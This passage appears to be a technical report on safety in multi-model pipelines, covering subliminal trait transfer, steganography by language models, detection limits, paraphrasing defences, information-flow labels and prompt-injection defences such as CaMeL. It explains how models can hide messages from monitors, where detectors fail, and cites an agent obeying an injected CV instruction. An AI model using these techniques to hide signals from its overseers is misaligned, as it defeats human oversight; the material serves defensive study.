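Developers sometimes train a student model, use it to write training data for the next student, and repeat the process. By a rough calculation, traits could fade at very different rates along such a chain. The letter-counting student kept 32.5 of its teacher's 67.9 points of improvement, or 48 percent. If each generation kept the same share, less than 0.1 percent of the improvement would remain after ten generations. Feng and colleagues' best student kept about 87 percent of its teacher's preference for cats, assuming that the teacher always named cats. At that rate, about a quarter of the preference would remain after ten generations.

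In practice, the share of a trait that passes on would vary from one generation to the next. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about the same preference for bears could pass on very different amounts of it, depending on how they had acquired it. A trait that looks weak in the third generation might therefore pass strongly to the fourth. Selection can also counteract the decline. If developers keep the students that win the most games, and some win by cheating, each round of selection favours students that cheat.

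### Before training on model-written data

The company can take the following steps before it replaces model A.

1. **Write down what the student must not acquire, and test the teacher for it.** Here that is the habit of promising refunds. If another model can write the training data and doesn't have the habit, use that model and test it too. This is better than any filter.

2. **Find out where both models came from.** Prefer a student whose base model is unrelated to the teacher's. Different names are not enough, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o showed. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* also recommends that safety evaluations look at the origins of models and data, not only at behaviour.

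3. **Train on text instead of probabilities if the results are good enough.** If not, remove the tokens related to the trait from the probabilities, and don't rely on a different base model for protection.

4. **Filter the content anyway.** Tell the filter exactly what to look for, including indirect signs such as an unusually apologetic tone before a decision about money. This catches the clues that a student from any family could learn.

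5. **Train a control student.** Have a model without the habit answer the same customer questions, and train a second student on those answers with identical settings. Compare the two students, because a comparison with the untrained model would mix up the teacher's influence with the effects of training in general.

6. **Test in the conditions of actual use.** Run the tests with the system prompt from training and with the one that customers will get. Include ordinary conversations as well as direct questions. Some of Feng and colleagues' students didn't name their animal when asked for a favourite but mentioned it in everyday answers. Test during training too, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found that traits can appear and fade before the end.

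7. **Decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable.** If the student promises more unjustified refunds than the control by more than that margin, change the teacher or the base model. Another round of filtering is unlikely to help if the filter already finds nothing.

8. **Repeat the tests after any change to the training.** A dataset that did nothing with full fine-tuning can transfer a trait with LoRA, and 500,000 examples can transfer one that 10,000 did not.

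These tests can miss a backdoor. If model A promises refunds only to customers who mention a lawyer, and no test question includes that word, both students will look equally safe. When the company cannot rule out such a trigger and the harm would be serious, it should not train on A's answers at all.

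## Hidden messages in ordinary text

Subliminal learning is unintentional, but a stage could also hide a message in ordinary-looking text on purpose, which is called steganography. In the running example, model A might mark its answers in a way that staff reading them would not notice but a judge from the same developer would recognise. It might also include a hidden signal showing which customers are behind on payments.

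### The prisoners' problem

Simmons described the basic situation in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters and will punish them at the first sign of a code. Encryption doesn't help, because scrambled text would give them away, so they have to hide that there is a secret message. In a pipeline, the sender might be a writing model, the receiver the judge, and the warden any person or program that checks the text in between.

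A passive warden only reads letters, whereas an active warden also changes them. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) mentions that postal censors in the Second World War often deleted innocent-looking sentences at random, in case they carried a secret. A rewriter in a pipeline can also act as an active warden.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the passive warden's job as a statistical test. The warden sees a text and has to decide whether it came from the distribution of ordinary texts, C, or of message-carrying texts, S. The relative entropy between them measures how different the two distributions are:

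D(C‖S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x) ÷ P_S(x)).

The sum runs over every possible text x. If the distributions are identical, D is 0, and Cachin calls the system perfectly secure.

Suppose 56 percent of message-carrying answers contain a list, compared with 50 percent of ordinary answers, and the two kinds differ in no other way. The relative entropy is then 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.56) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.44), or about 0.01 bits.

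Pinsker's inequality turns this number into a limit on detection. It concerns total variation, which is the largest possible difference between the share of message-carrying texts that a detector flags and the share of ordinary texts that it flags:

total variation ≤ √(D ÷ 2).

Here D must be in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats, so 0.01 bits is about 0.00693 nats, and the limit is √(0.00693 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.059. A detector can therefore flag message-carrying texts at most about 6 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. If half of all texts carried messages, a detector would be right at most 53 percent of the time. In the example, flagging every answer with a list comes very close to this limit.

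A warden who must never accuse an innocent writer does even worse and, by Cachin's bound, misses at least 99.3 percent (2^(−0.01)) of the texts that carry messages.

The limit applies to a single text, but evidence accumulates over many. Among 1,000 answers from one model, the warden would expect about 500 lists in ordinary writing and 560 if every answer carried a message. Chance would typically shift the count by about 16, so the difference would stand out. Cachin shows that, for a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of missing a persistent sender falls exponentially with the number of independent messages. A company looking for hidden messages should therefore pool the evidence from each model's answers instead of judging every answer separately.

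All of this assumes the warden knows what ordinary text looks like. Cachin warned that the theory is only as good as its model of real messages. Anwar and colleagues point out that the problem is circular for language models, because to collect ordinary text from a suspect model, a tester would already have to know which of its texts hide nothing.

Hopper and colleagues replaced Cachin's all-powerful warden with one that has limited computing time. This warden can collect as many ordinary texts as time allows. It then receives texts from a source that is either the sender or an ordinary writer, and has to say which. Its advantage is

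|Pr(warden says "hidden" when it is the sender) − Pr(warden says "hidden" when it is not)|.

A system is secure if no warden with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible advantage. Hopper and colleagues proved that such systems exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The text must also be unpredictable enough that no possible next passage has a probability of one half or more. The proof requires a sender that can draw fresh samples of ordinary text on demand, which a language model does every time it answers a prompt. Hopper and colleagues doubted that a person could do this reliably.

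### How much an answer can hide

The entropy of a text limits how much it can hide. If M is the hidden message and S is the text, then

I(M; S) = H(S) − H(S | M) ≤ H(S),

because H(S | M), the uncertainty about the text that remains once the message is known, cannot be negative. A text that is always the same can't carry a message. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens, with an average uncertainty of half a bit about each. It can hide at most 150 bits, and Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that existing methods come close to this maximum. Narrow output formats lower the limit, but secret 1 needs only 2 bits, and whether a customer has missed a payment needs at most 1.

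A model's owner can also reduce how much information the text can hide without changing the text. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over a server and hides the model's weights in its answers. A language model picks its tokens using pseudorandom numbers computed from a starting value called a seed, so a second, trusted computer that has the prompt and the seed can work out what an uncompromised server would have written. Small rounding differences between the machines still allow some hidden information, but for one model with 30 billion parameters, the attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity without detection. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

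This check works against a tampered server but not against a model that has learned to hide messages, because the trusted computer runs the same model and would produce the same hidden message.

Rounding differences also make the check prone to false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41 and 87 percent of honest responses, depending on the model, contained at least one token that differed from the trusted computer's. They therefore built a monitor that pools evidence over many responses. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each response. For example, if at most 10 percent of honest responses contain a suspicious mismatch, a response with one can multiply the score by up to 5.5, and a response without one can lower it by up to half. For an honest server with a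 rate of 10 percent, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average.

The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, as long as the prompts and software stay similar to those used for calibration. In simulated streams of responses, the monitor detected attackers who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 responses. A simpler alarm, which went off at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' rules classed as dangerous, missed all of these attacks and went off in every honest stream.

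Attackers who knew the seed could stay hidden by sending less. When they sent about 0.03 bits per token on one model, the monitor detected nothing in 250 responses. That rate is far too slow to be practical for stealing a large model's weights, but a 300-token answer would still carry about 9 bits, more than enough for either secret in the running example.

### When reading the text cannot help

If D is 0, the warden learns nothing, even by pooling a million texts. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) showed in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* that D can be 0 for any distribution of ordinary text that the sender knows exactly. They tested their method with the language model GPT-2 and with models that generate speech and images. The difference between ordinary and message-carrying outputs was no larger than the computer's rounding error.

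No amount of inspection by people or programs can therefore prove that a text hides nothing. But perfect secrecy requires the sender and receiver to share a key in advance, and the sender to control precisely how it chooses each token. A model that can only write answers doesn't obviously have that control, though a compromised server does. Perfect secrecy also protects a message only from detection, so rewriting the text may still destroy it.

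Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that language models could hide simple messages when instructed or trained to, but became less reliable as the task got more complex. The tests also found that models could build much more sophisticated schemes with software tools. These findings come from summaries by Anwar and colleagues and by Dimgba and Williams in *StegoGuard-LM* (2026).

### A system that hid information without intent

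Training can produce hidden messages that nobody intended. CycleGAN, an image-translation system from 2017, learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and maps back into photographs. Its training rewarded outputs that looked like real maps or photographs, and round-trip translations that reproduced the original image.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that CycleGAN reconstructed photographs too accurately from the maps it had made of them. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. The system had kept the details in the map as variations too faint for people to see. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map disrupted the reconstruction almost completely, and saving the map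 as a compressed JPEG file destroyed it.

Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the original photograph. CycleGAN's training rewarded reconstruction anyway, and adding faint variations to the map was a way to get the reward while keeping the map realistic. The hidden information resulted from this training goal, not from any intention to deceive. Chu and colleagues concluded that developers should be careful with training goals that span several networks.

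The company in the running example could create a similar incentive by training the writing models and the judge together and rewarding them whenever the judge correctly predicted a customer's satisfaction. Customers who have missed payments are probably less satisfied, so the writing models would earn more reward by passing this information to the judge. A filter that removed explicit mentions of payments would not remove this incentive.

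### Comparing the receiver with an outsider

A hidden message is useful only if it changes what the receiver does. Anwar and colleagues use this to look for messages that the text itself doesn't reveal. They compare how much a text helps the suspected receiver with how much it helps an outsider, an equally capable model that doesn't know the code. For each reader, the benefit is the improvement in its performance on some task, which is a form of usable information. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two benefits:

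gap = (receiver with text − receiver without) − (outsider with text − outsider without).

Suppose the company suspects that the answers secretly tell the judge who has missed a payment. It picks 500 customers who have and 500 who haven't, and asks both models to guess which is which, first from the customer's question alone and then with the answer added. These are made-up results:

| | Question only | Question and answer | Benefit |
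|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Outsider | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

The gap is 25 − 5 = 20 percentage points, which is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 of the judge's benefit, so the outsider can't use four-fifths of the information that the judge can.

To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues trained models to summarise loan applications and then to accept or reject each one from the summary alone. The right decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, which the models were not allowed to state in the summary. Each model learned to signal the nationality in one of six ways, two based on layout, two on wording and two on content. A reader who missed the signal could make the right decision at most about 70 percent of the time, by relying on the applicant's finances.

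The trained receivers were right every time, beating the outsider by 27 to 52 percentage points. For four of the six signals, the outsider was right 66 to 74 percent of the time, about as often as the finances allowed. For the other two, it did little better than chance, which made those gaps look much larger.

One of these two large gaps was overestimated. The outsider had learned from short, bulleted summaries, and it accepted nearly every applicant when given long, analytical ones. When Anwar and colleagues had it first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 percent, which would reduce the gap from 52 points to about 35. Rewriting didn't help with the other signal, where the summaries included invented concerns about the applicant. These concerns misled the outsider, but the receiver had learned to ignore them. The researchers therefore consider that 48-point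 gap real.

A weak outsider can also make the gap too small. In another experiment, the outsider was a smaller model that did badly without the text, so even a partly scrambled text helped it more than it helped the receiver. The gap was negative even though the outsider could not read part of the text. It is safer to try several outsiders of different abilities, and to check first that they do as well as the receiver on texts known to hide nothing.

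A secret can leak even when the gap is small. If an answer openly mentions two missed payments, the judge and the outsider benefit equally, and the gap is zero. The company still needs the classifier test to find out whether the record has leaked.

The gap can also miss a message unrelated to the chosen task. If the company tests for missed payments but the answers secretly contain the customer's address, it will find nothing. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message would go undetected by all of them. A message may also become useful only when the receiver gets other information later, and a receiver with information about the test might deliberately do badly on it. The test works best for checking a specific concern, such as whether the judge is receiving information about missed payments, under conditions close to actual use.

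### Paraphrasing against hidden messages

An active warden can skip detection and simply rewrite everything. Anwar and colleagues tried this on their loan summaries with two sets of instructions. The light paraphraser was told to keep every detail, and the thorough one was told to disrupt any possible hidden signal while preserving the meaning. The table shows how often the receiver still made the right decision:

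| Where the signal was | Before | Light paraphrase | Thorough paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, first signal | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Layout, second signal | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first signal | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second signal | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Content, first signal | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Content, second signal | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The light paraphraser removed only one of the six signals. The thorough one disrupted all four that depended on layout or wording. Some trace of the signal probably survived where the receiver's accuracy was 38 percent, because a receiver that reversed its decisions would be right 62 percent of the time.

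Neither paraphraser had much effect on the signals in the content, such as which facts a summary mentioned or how it interpreted them, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning.

The thorough paraphraser also damaged the summaries. The model that wrote the paraphrases compared samples of them with the originals and flagged 16 percent of the thorough ones for losing or changing relevant content, compared with 3 percent of the light ones. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, 12 years of employment became "a decade and a half". On summaries with no hidden signal, thorough paraphrasing reduced the share of correct rejections from 67 to 59 percent and raised the share of correct acceptances from 71 to 74 percent, apparently because vaguer wording made weak finances look better.

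These problems also affect a test that Anthropic has used to look for hidden reasoning. Researchers train one copy of a model on another model's written reasoning and a second copy on a paraphrase of it, then compare how well the two copies perform. If both do equally well, either there was no hidden content or the paraphrase preserved it. If the second copy does worse, the paraphrase may have removed hidden content or damaged the ordinary reasoning. However, Anwar and colleagues planted their signals deliberately, and signals that arise during training may be easier to remove.

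### Rewriting every message or only the flagged ones

Since rewriting can damage an answer, a company might prefer to rewrite only the answers that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams tested both this approach and rewriting every answer, using answers by two small language models. They hid messages in 104 answers in three ways: through the model's choice of tokens, by substituting synonyms, and with invisible characters. A detector then scored each answer, and another model rewrote it. A separate rule always removed invisible characters.

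They tried the detector at a sensitive setting, which balanced missed messages against false alarms, and a cautious one, which was meant to flag about 1 percent of clean answers. The first three rows of the table show how many of the 104 messages the receiver could no longer recover in full.

| | Rewrite everything | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token choices | 104 | 104 | 51 |
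| Synonyms | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible characters | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean answers changed (of 104) | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriter had disrupted 103 of the 104 synonym messages, but with the cautious detector it disrupted only one, because the detector hardly ever flagged them. A better rewriter would not have helped. The sensitive setting caught more messages but changed a third of the clean answers, which would mean about 3,400 unnecessary rewrites a day for a company handling 10,000 clean answers daily.

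The detector's overall result did not show this weakness. Across all kinds of message, it scored a message-carrying answer higher than a clean one about 90 percent of the time. For synonyms alone, the figure was 73 percent. A company should test a detector on each kind of message separately, at the setting it plans to use.

The average change in content can mislead in the same way. In a smaller set of 48 clean answers, the average similarity between the original and delivered versions was 0.987, where 1 means identical, but 32 of those answers had not changed. Among the 16 that the rewriter had changed, the average was 0.960 and the lowest was 0.924. These scores don't measure whether the rewriter preserved the facts, since an answer with the wrong refund deadline can be very similar to the original. The model that did the rewriting also measured the similarity.

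The synonym messages were only one to four bits long, and the hiding methods were fairly simple. A receiver that didn't recover a whole message might still have recovered part of it. Dimgba and Williams also let a simulated sender switch methods after a failure. This sender delivered 19 bits in the last round instead of 10, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

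The company in the running example already rewrites every answer in its house style. Rewriting is the stronger of the two defences against signals in layout and wording, and it doesn't depend on a detector. But it doesn't protect against messages the rewriter itself hides, because the rewriter's text goes straight to the judge.

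## Labels on data and the guarantee of noninterference

Information-flow control tracks where data came from, whereas detectors and rewriters work on the content of a text. A program attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the labels through every computation, and blocks any transfer to a receiver that isn't allowed to have data with that label. For example, if a model used a customer's record to write an answer, the program withholds the answer from a judge model that isn't allowed to have the record, even if the wording hides the record well.

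### A lattice of labels

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) worked out what structure such labels need. In one example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a label is any subset of those three categories. Data may flow to a place only if the place's label includes every category in the data's label. A file that combines medical and financial data gets the union of the two labels, {medical, financial}, so it can go only to places whose labels include both.

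The label of combined data is called the join, and it must be at least as restrictive as the label of each part. Otherwise, a program allowed to publish a + b but not a could reveal a by setting b to 0. Permission to copy must also be transitive, because a program that may copy a to b and b to c can copy a to c through b. If each step in a pipeline obeys the labels, every sequence of steps therefore does too, so the designer can check the steps one at a time.

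The same method works for integrity, with a category for data that outsiders could have influenced. *APPA* (2026), a design for agents, covers confidentiality and integrity in one label, which contains a set of permitted readers and a level of trust. Combined data keeps only the readers permitted for all its parts and takes the lowest level of trust among those parts.

### The running example by hand

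Two tags are enough to start with. "Record" marks data that depends on the customer's private record, and "untrusted" marks data that an outsider could have influenced, such as the customer's question. The refund policy has neither tag.

| Step | Label of the result | What the receiver accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models A to D write answers from the policy {}, the question {untrusted} and the record {record} | {record, untrusted} | Rewriter: {record, untrusted} | Allowed |
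| The rewriter edits the answers for the judge | {record, untrusted} | Judge: {untrusted} | Blocked |
| The company sends an answer to the customer | {record, untrusted} | Customer: {record, untrusted} | Allowed |

The answers cannot reach the judge. Replacing the customer's details with placeholders doesn't help, because the edited copy still depends on the record. For example, the advice that remains can still hint at missed payments.

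The company could have the models draft answers from the question and policy alone, and have a program fill in the customer's details after the ranking. The drafts would then carry only the "untrusted" tag, so the judge could read them, but the models could no longer adapt their advice to the customer's situation. The alternative is declassification, in which somebody authorises a particular release despite the label.

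The judge's ranking of these drafts is also untrusted, because a customer could put an instruction to the judge in the question. If the company may use only trusted data to decide which models to keep, the labels block the ranking as well. To use it, the company needs an endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification. For example, a program could accept the ranking as trusted only if it is one of the 24 possible orders of four answers. No instruction could then pass beyond the judge, though a customer could still influence the order.

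This scheme doesn't work well for Secret 1. An "author" tag on the file names would keep them from the judge. But the text of an answer also depends on which model wrote it, so by the same rule every answer would need the tag, and the judge couldn't read any of them. The company has to declassify the text and rely on the tests for style and self-preference.

### What noninterference requires

Labels are a mechanism. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined a property that such a mechanism should guarantee. Take any history of commands that users have given to a system, and delete the commands of one group, G. If the output that another user sees is the same with and without the deletion, for every possible history, then G does not interfere with that user:

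output(full history) = output(history without G's commands).

Their example concerns the commands that create, change or delete a certain file. If those commands don't interfere with a user, and the file did not exist at the start, the system must always report to that user that the file doesn't exist. In the pipeline, the judge would have to receive the same input whether or not anyone had ever entered a missed payment in the record.

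A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so for a pipeline the condition has to compare probabilities. For any fixed public input x, any two values s and s′ of the secret, and every possible observation o,

Pr(o | x, s) = Pr(o | x, s′).

Suppose that for one question, the answers mention instalment plans in 40 percent of runs if the customer has missed two payments and in 10 percent if the customer has missed none. Either customer could have received any given answer, but the distributions differ, so the pipeline fails the condition. If the condition holds, a reader learns nothing about the secret from the observation beyond what the public input already reveals, even with unlimited computing power. A swap test can show that the condition is false, but no number of swaps can prove that it holds for every input and every secret.

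Noninterference doesn't stop the judge from inferring the secret from permitted input, such as a question about late fees. Goguen and Meseguer exclude this kind of inference from their approach.

### Flows that copy nothing

Denning distinguished explicit flows, in which a program transfers data directly, from implicit flows, in which a secret decides whether a transfer happens. In the following lines, the number of missed payments never leaves the record:

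```
show_plans = false
if missed_payments > 0:
    show_plans = true
send_to_judge(show_plans)
```

The judge still receives information about whether there were any. A tracker that follows only copied data would miss this, because `true` and `false` are public constants.

J. S. Fenton's remedy in the 1970s was to label the program counter, which keeps track of the instruction that the program is carrying out. Inside the branch, the counter takes the label of the condition, and every assignment inherits it. The variable `show_plans` therefore gets the "record" tag when the program sets it to `true`, and the last line is blocked. But if the customer has missed no payments, the program skips the assignment and the variable stays public. Fenton showed that two such branches in a row can leak the secret in both cases:

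```
a = false
b = false
if missed_payments == 0:
    a = true
if a == false:
    b = true
send_to_judge(b)
```

| Missed payments | Final a | Label of a | Final b | Label of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | {record} | false | {} |
| 2 | false | {} | true | {} |

The value of b always shows whether the customer has missed a payment, but b is always labelled public. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a leak of this kind in CaMeL, a working defence for agents.

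Denning's solution was to have a compiler examine both branches in advance and raise the label of `a` even when the program skips the assignment. Another solution is to stop the program whenever a branch on secret data tries to change a public variable. The program above would then stop at `a = true` if there were no missed payments and run to the end if there were two, so whether it finishes reveals one bit about the secret. Denning warned that the owner of a program might read a secret from a log of aborted operations, and an automatic retry loop creates a similar opportunity. Garby and colleagues point out that a loop outside the tracked program can repeat such a leak until it reveals the whole secret.

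Implicit flows are easy to create in a pipeline. If a program uses a shorter judge prompt for customers in arrears, the choice of prompt reveals that a customer is in arrears, even though the prompt contains nothing from the customer's record. *SPA* (2026) handles this by checking an agent's plan before running it. Every step inside a branch inherits the label of the branch's condition, and the checker rejects the step if the receiver is not allowed to receive data with that label.

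### Why labels spread through model calls

In ordinary code, a compiler can determine that `z = x + y` doesn't use `w`. Nobody can read a model's weights in this way, and any token in a prompt may affect any later token. The usual rule is therefore to label a model's output with the join of the labels of everything in its context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a conservative over-approximation. The rule treats the output as depending on all of those inputs, even though it might not.

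The labels then accumulate. In the design of *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), an agent's whole context becomes confidential as soon as it reads one protected record. Suppose the rewriter in the running example keeps its conversation history all day. After it serves the first customer, its context and everything it writes carry that customer's tag. The second customer may not see data derived from the first customer's record, so the labels block the second answer and every later one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for this problem, in which labels spread to cover everything and no longer distinguish one piece of data from another.

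Starting a new conversation for each customer solves the rewriter's problem, but it doesn't help when one call needs both confidential and public material. Labeling each field of the record separately helps somewhat, because if a model reads only the contract type, its answer doesn't need the payment history's label.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, measured how often the broad label is wrong. They reconstructed model calls from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects and checked which inputs each output visibly reflected. Only 12 to 14 percent of the inputs had no visible effect. The broad label is therefore usually right for a single call, and a perfect tracker would remove few labels. It would help more in a long chain of calls, where one unnecessary label spreads to everything downstream.

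Their tool, Sightline, predicts which inputs an output used from the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. When set to miss about 1 percent of the inputs that mattered, it removed 44 to 66 percent of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. But the 1 percent is an average over many programs, and Xu and colleagues note that misses tend to cluster within a program, so a company with one pipeline might see almost none or a great many. They also prove that low attention to an input doesn't guarantee that the output is independent of it.

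### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues accept the broad labels and study what such labels can guarantee. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents. A program can send a message to a model, receive a reply, run the reply as code, copy a conversation for a side task and discard the copy, or clear the conversation. Every value has a label, and a conversation's label is the join of the labels of all the messages sent in it. Code from a reply runs with the conversation's label on the program counter, so everything it computes also carries that label.

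One example shows how this detects an implicit flow through a conversation. A program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, the program asks the model for the value of x. The interpreter stops the program at the second message, because a branch on secret data may not change a public conversation.

The main theorem is a version of the probabilistic condition that makes an exception for runs that never finish, including those that the labels block. Suppose a program produces these results:

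| | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret is 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Secret is 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The theorem requires that the larger of the two rows' values for each answer, here 50 and 50 percent, add up to at most 100 percent. If they do, the two rows could become identical if the unfinished runs finished in a suitable way. If the second row were 40, 60 and 0, the larger values would be 50 and 60 percent, which add up to 110 percent, and the program would violate the theorem's requirement.

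When every run finishes, the rows must be identical. Otherwise, the difference between them is at most the average share of unfinished runs, where the difference is half the sum of the differences for each answer. In the table, the difference and the average share are both 15 percent. A pipeline that rarely gets blocked can therefore leak only a little per run, though the leaks add up over repeated runs.

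The theorem holds for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes at run time, and computer-checked proofs cover both the theorem and the interpreter. It assumes that data is labeled correctly when it enters the program and that each reply depends only on the conversation so far, but it doesn't assume that the model is well behaved. To keep data from reaching a forbidden destination, the developer must also put a label check at that destination.

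Some defences, including the agent system FIDES, track only explicit flows. Garby and colleagues argue that this guarantee is weakest where data can act as instructions, because leaks through control flow can then be efficient. Suppose a model reads the customer's record and writes a plan that calls one of eight public templates. The plan copies nothing from the record, but the choice of template can carry 3 bits, and ten such choices can carry 30. The developer of a conventional program wrote its branches and can inspect them, whereas an agent's model can create new branches in response to what it reads.

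Garby and colleagues also tested whether an agent in this language could do useful work. The agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 runs on banking tasks with GPT-5.2, with the labels enforced throughout. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. But in two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the agent's plan would never contain, so those cases are weak evidence about the labels. Both successful attacks came from one combination in the remaining third. There, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

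Randori had endorsed the contents of that file, as the task required. Without endorsements, the labels blocked the attack but made three of the 16 tasks impossible. A second theorem shows that endorsing data, which relabels it from untrusted to trusted, leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof of noninterference covers only the observations that its model includes. The LLMbda theorem compares final values and conversations, so it doesn't cover how long a run took or what it did to shared hardware. Denning likewise excluded covert channels such as system load. In the running example, the judge's host could measure the time between two requests even if every label were correct.

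The proof also doesn't cover information in a model's weights. The theorem compares two runs that use the same model and differ only in their labelled inputs. If the company had fine-tuned the rewriter on old customer records, the rewriter could repeat one in a conversation with no confidential input, and the text would have a public label. The company could put a permanent "record" tag on everything this rewriter produces, but then the judge couldn't read any of it. Keeping private records out of the training data is more practical.

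The assumption that a reply depends only on the conversation can also fail, because a provider may add unlabeled details from earlier conversations to the prompt.

### Graded labels

A yes-or-no tag doesn't distinguish an answer that quotes the whole record from one that the record barely affected. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing these tags with graded ones that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. This is still a proposal, and the main difficulty is finding a measure that suits the needs of a security policy.

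Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, developed one version. They add small random changes to the vectors that represent a passage in the prompt, and estimate how much information the next token gives about those changes. Near the original prompt, the estimate is

½ log₂ det(I + τM) bits,

where I is the identity matrix, τ sets the size of the random changes and M records how strongly changes in each direction shift the model's probabilities for the next token. If only one direction matters and its strength in M is λ, the formula reduces to ½ log₂(1 + τλ). It gives 1 bit when τλ is 3 and 2 bits when τλ is 15.

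In one example, an agent screens job applicants who need five years of experience. One CV shows only two years, but it contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent complies. The method attributes 82 bits to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. A policy could block the recommendation because an untrusted passage had the most influence.

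The score concerns small changes to a passage's vectors, not the amount of secret information in the passage. Whether a customer has missed a payment is at most 1 bit, but the passage that mentions it could score 40 bits. A company therefore can't assume that a limit of half a bit keeps the secret mostly safe. The score is also proven to be an upper bound only as the changes become very small, and replacing "two missed payments" with "none" is not a small change.

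Xu and colleagues found a more serious weakness. When a model gives one next token almost all the probability, small changes to the prompt hardly affect the probabilities, so the score approaches zero even if the passage determined the answer. They tested a version of the method that sums the scores for 32 output tokens. On the fifth of cases where the models were most confident, it ranked an input that mattered above one that didn't 63 to 75 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Sightline did so 91 to 96 percent of the time. Confident answers are common in decisions such as "approve" or "reject", which a policy often most needs to control.

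A cruder kind of graded label avoids this problem by counting what goes in. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, adds up the bytes of each kind of confidential data that an agent reads. Processing can't create information about a secret, so

information in the output ≤ information in the agent's state ≤ amount of secret data read.

This limit holds however much the agent writes and whatever happens inside the model, provided the agent has no other source for the secret. For a 2,000-byte customer record, the limit is 16,000 bits, which is too high to be useful. A narrower input makes the limit useful. If the company gives the writing models only the customer's contract type, which is one of four, the answers can reveal at most 2 bits from the record.

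## Separating the stages in practice

Labels protect data only if ordinary code checks them before the data moves. Several working designs allow such checks by splitting an assistant into parts and having a program carry data between them. Most of these designs target prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it should only process. A model receives the user's request and the text of an email, for example, as one stream of tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that nobody has a reliable way to make a model obey one part of that stream and only read the rest. Attackers already plant such text. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) reports that Khodayari and colleagues found about 15,300 injections when they crawled 1.2 billion web addresses.

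The designs differ in how they handle a request like "Find Bob's address in my last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting." Suppose an attacker sent that email and included an instruction for the assistant to use the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

### Two models and a controller

In Willison's two-model pattern, an ordinary program called the controller carries data between the privileged model, which can use tools, and the quarantined model, which can't. The request goes through three steps:

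1. The privileged model asks for the last email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for Bob's address in `$VAR1`. The controller shows the email to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to send a reminder to `$VAR2`.

Code therefore stops the email from adding a step, such as deleting the mailbox. The content of `$VAR2` still depends on the quarantined model, so if that model follows instructions in the email, the reminder goes to the attacker.

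Willison let the privileged model read the quarantined model's output only if the controller had checked that it was one of a fixed set of categories. Any other output stays hidden from the privileged model, even after another model has processed it, because an injected instruction can survive a summary. Willison called the whole solution "pretty bad", partly because a single programming mistake could expose the privileged model to the untrusted text.

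### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed the problem of the wrong address in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their system, CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before anything reads the email:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", email)
send_email(to=address, text="Our meeting is tomorrow.")
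```

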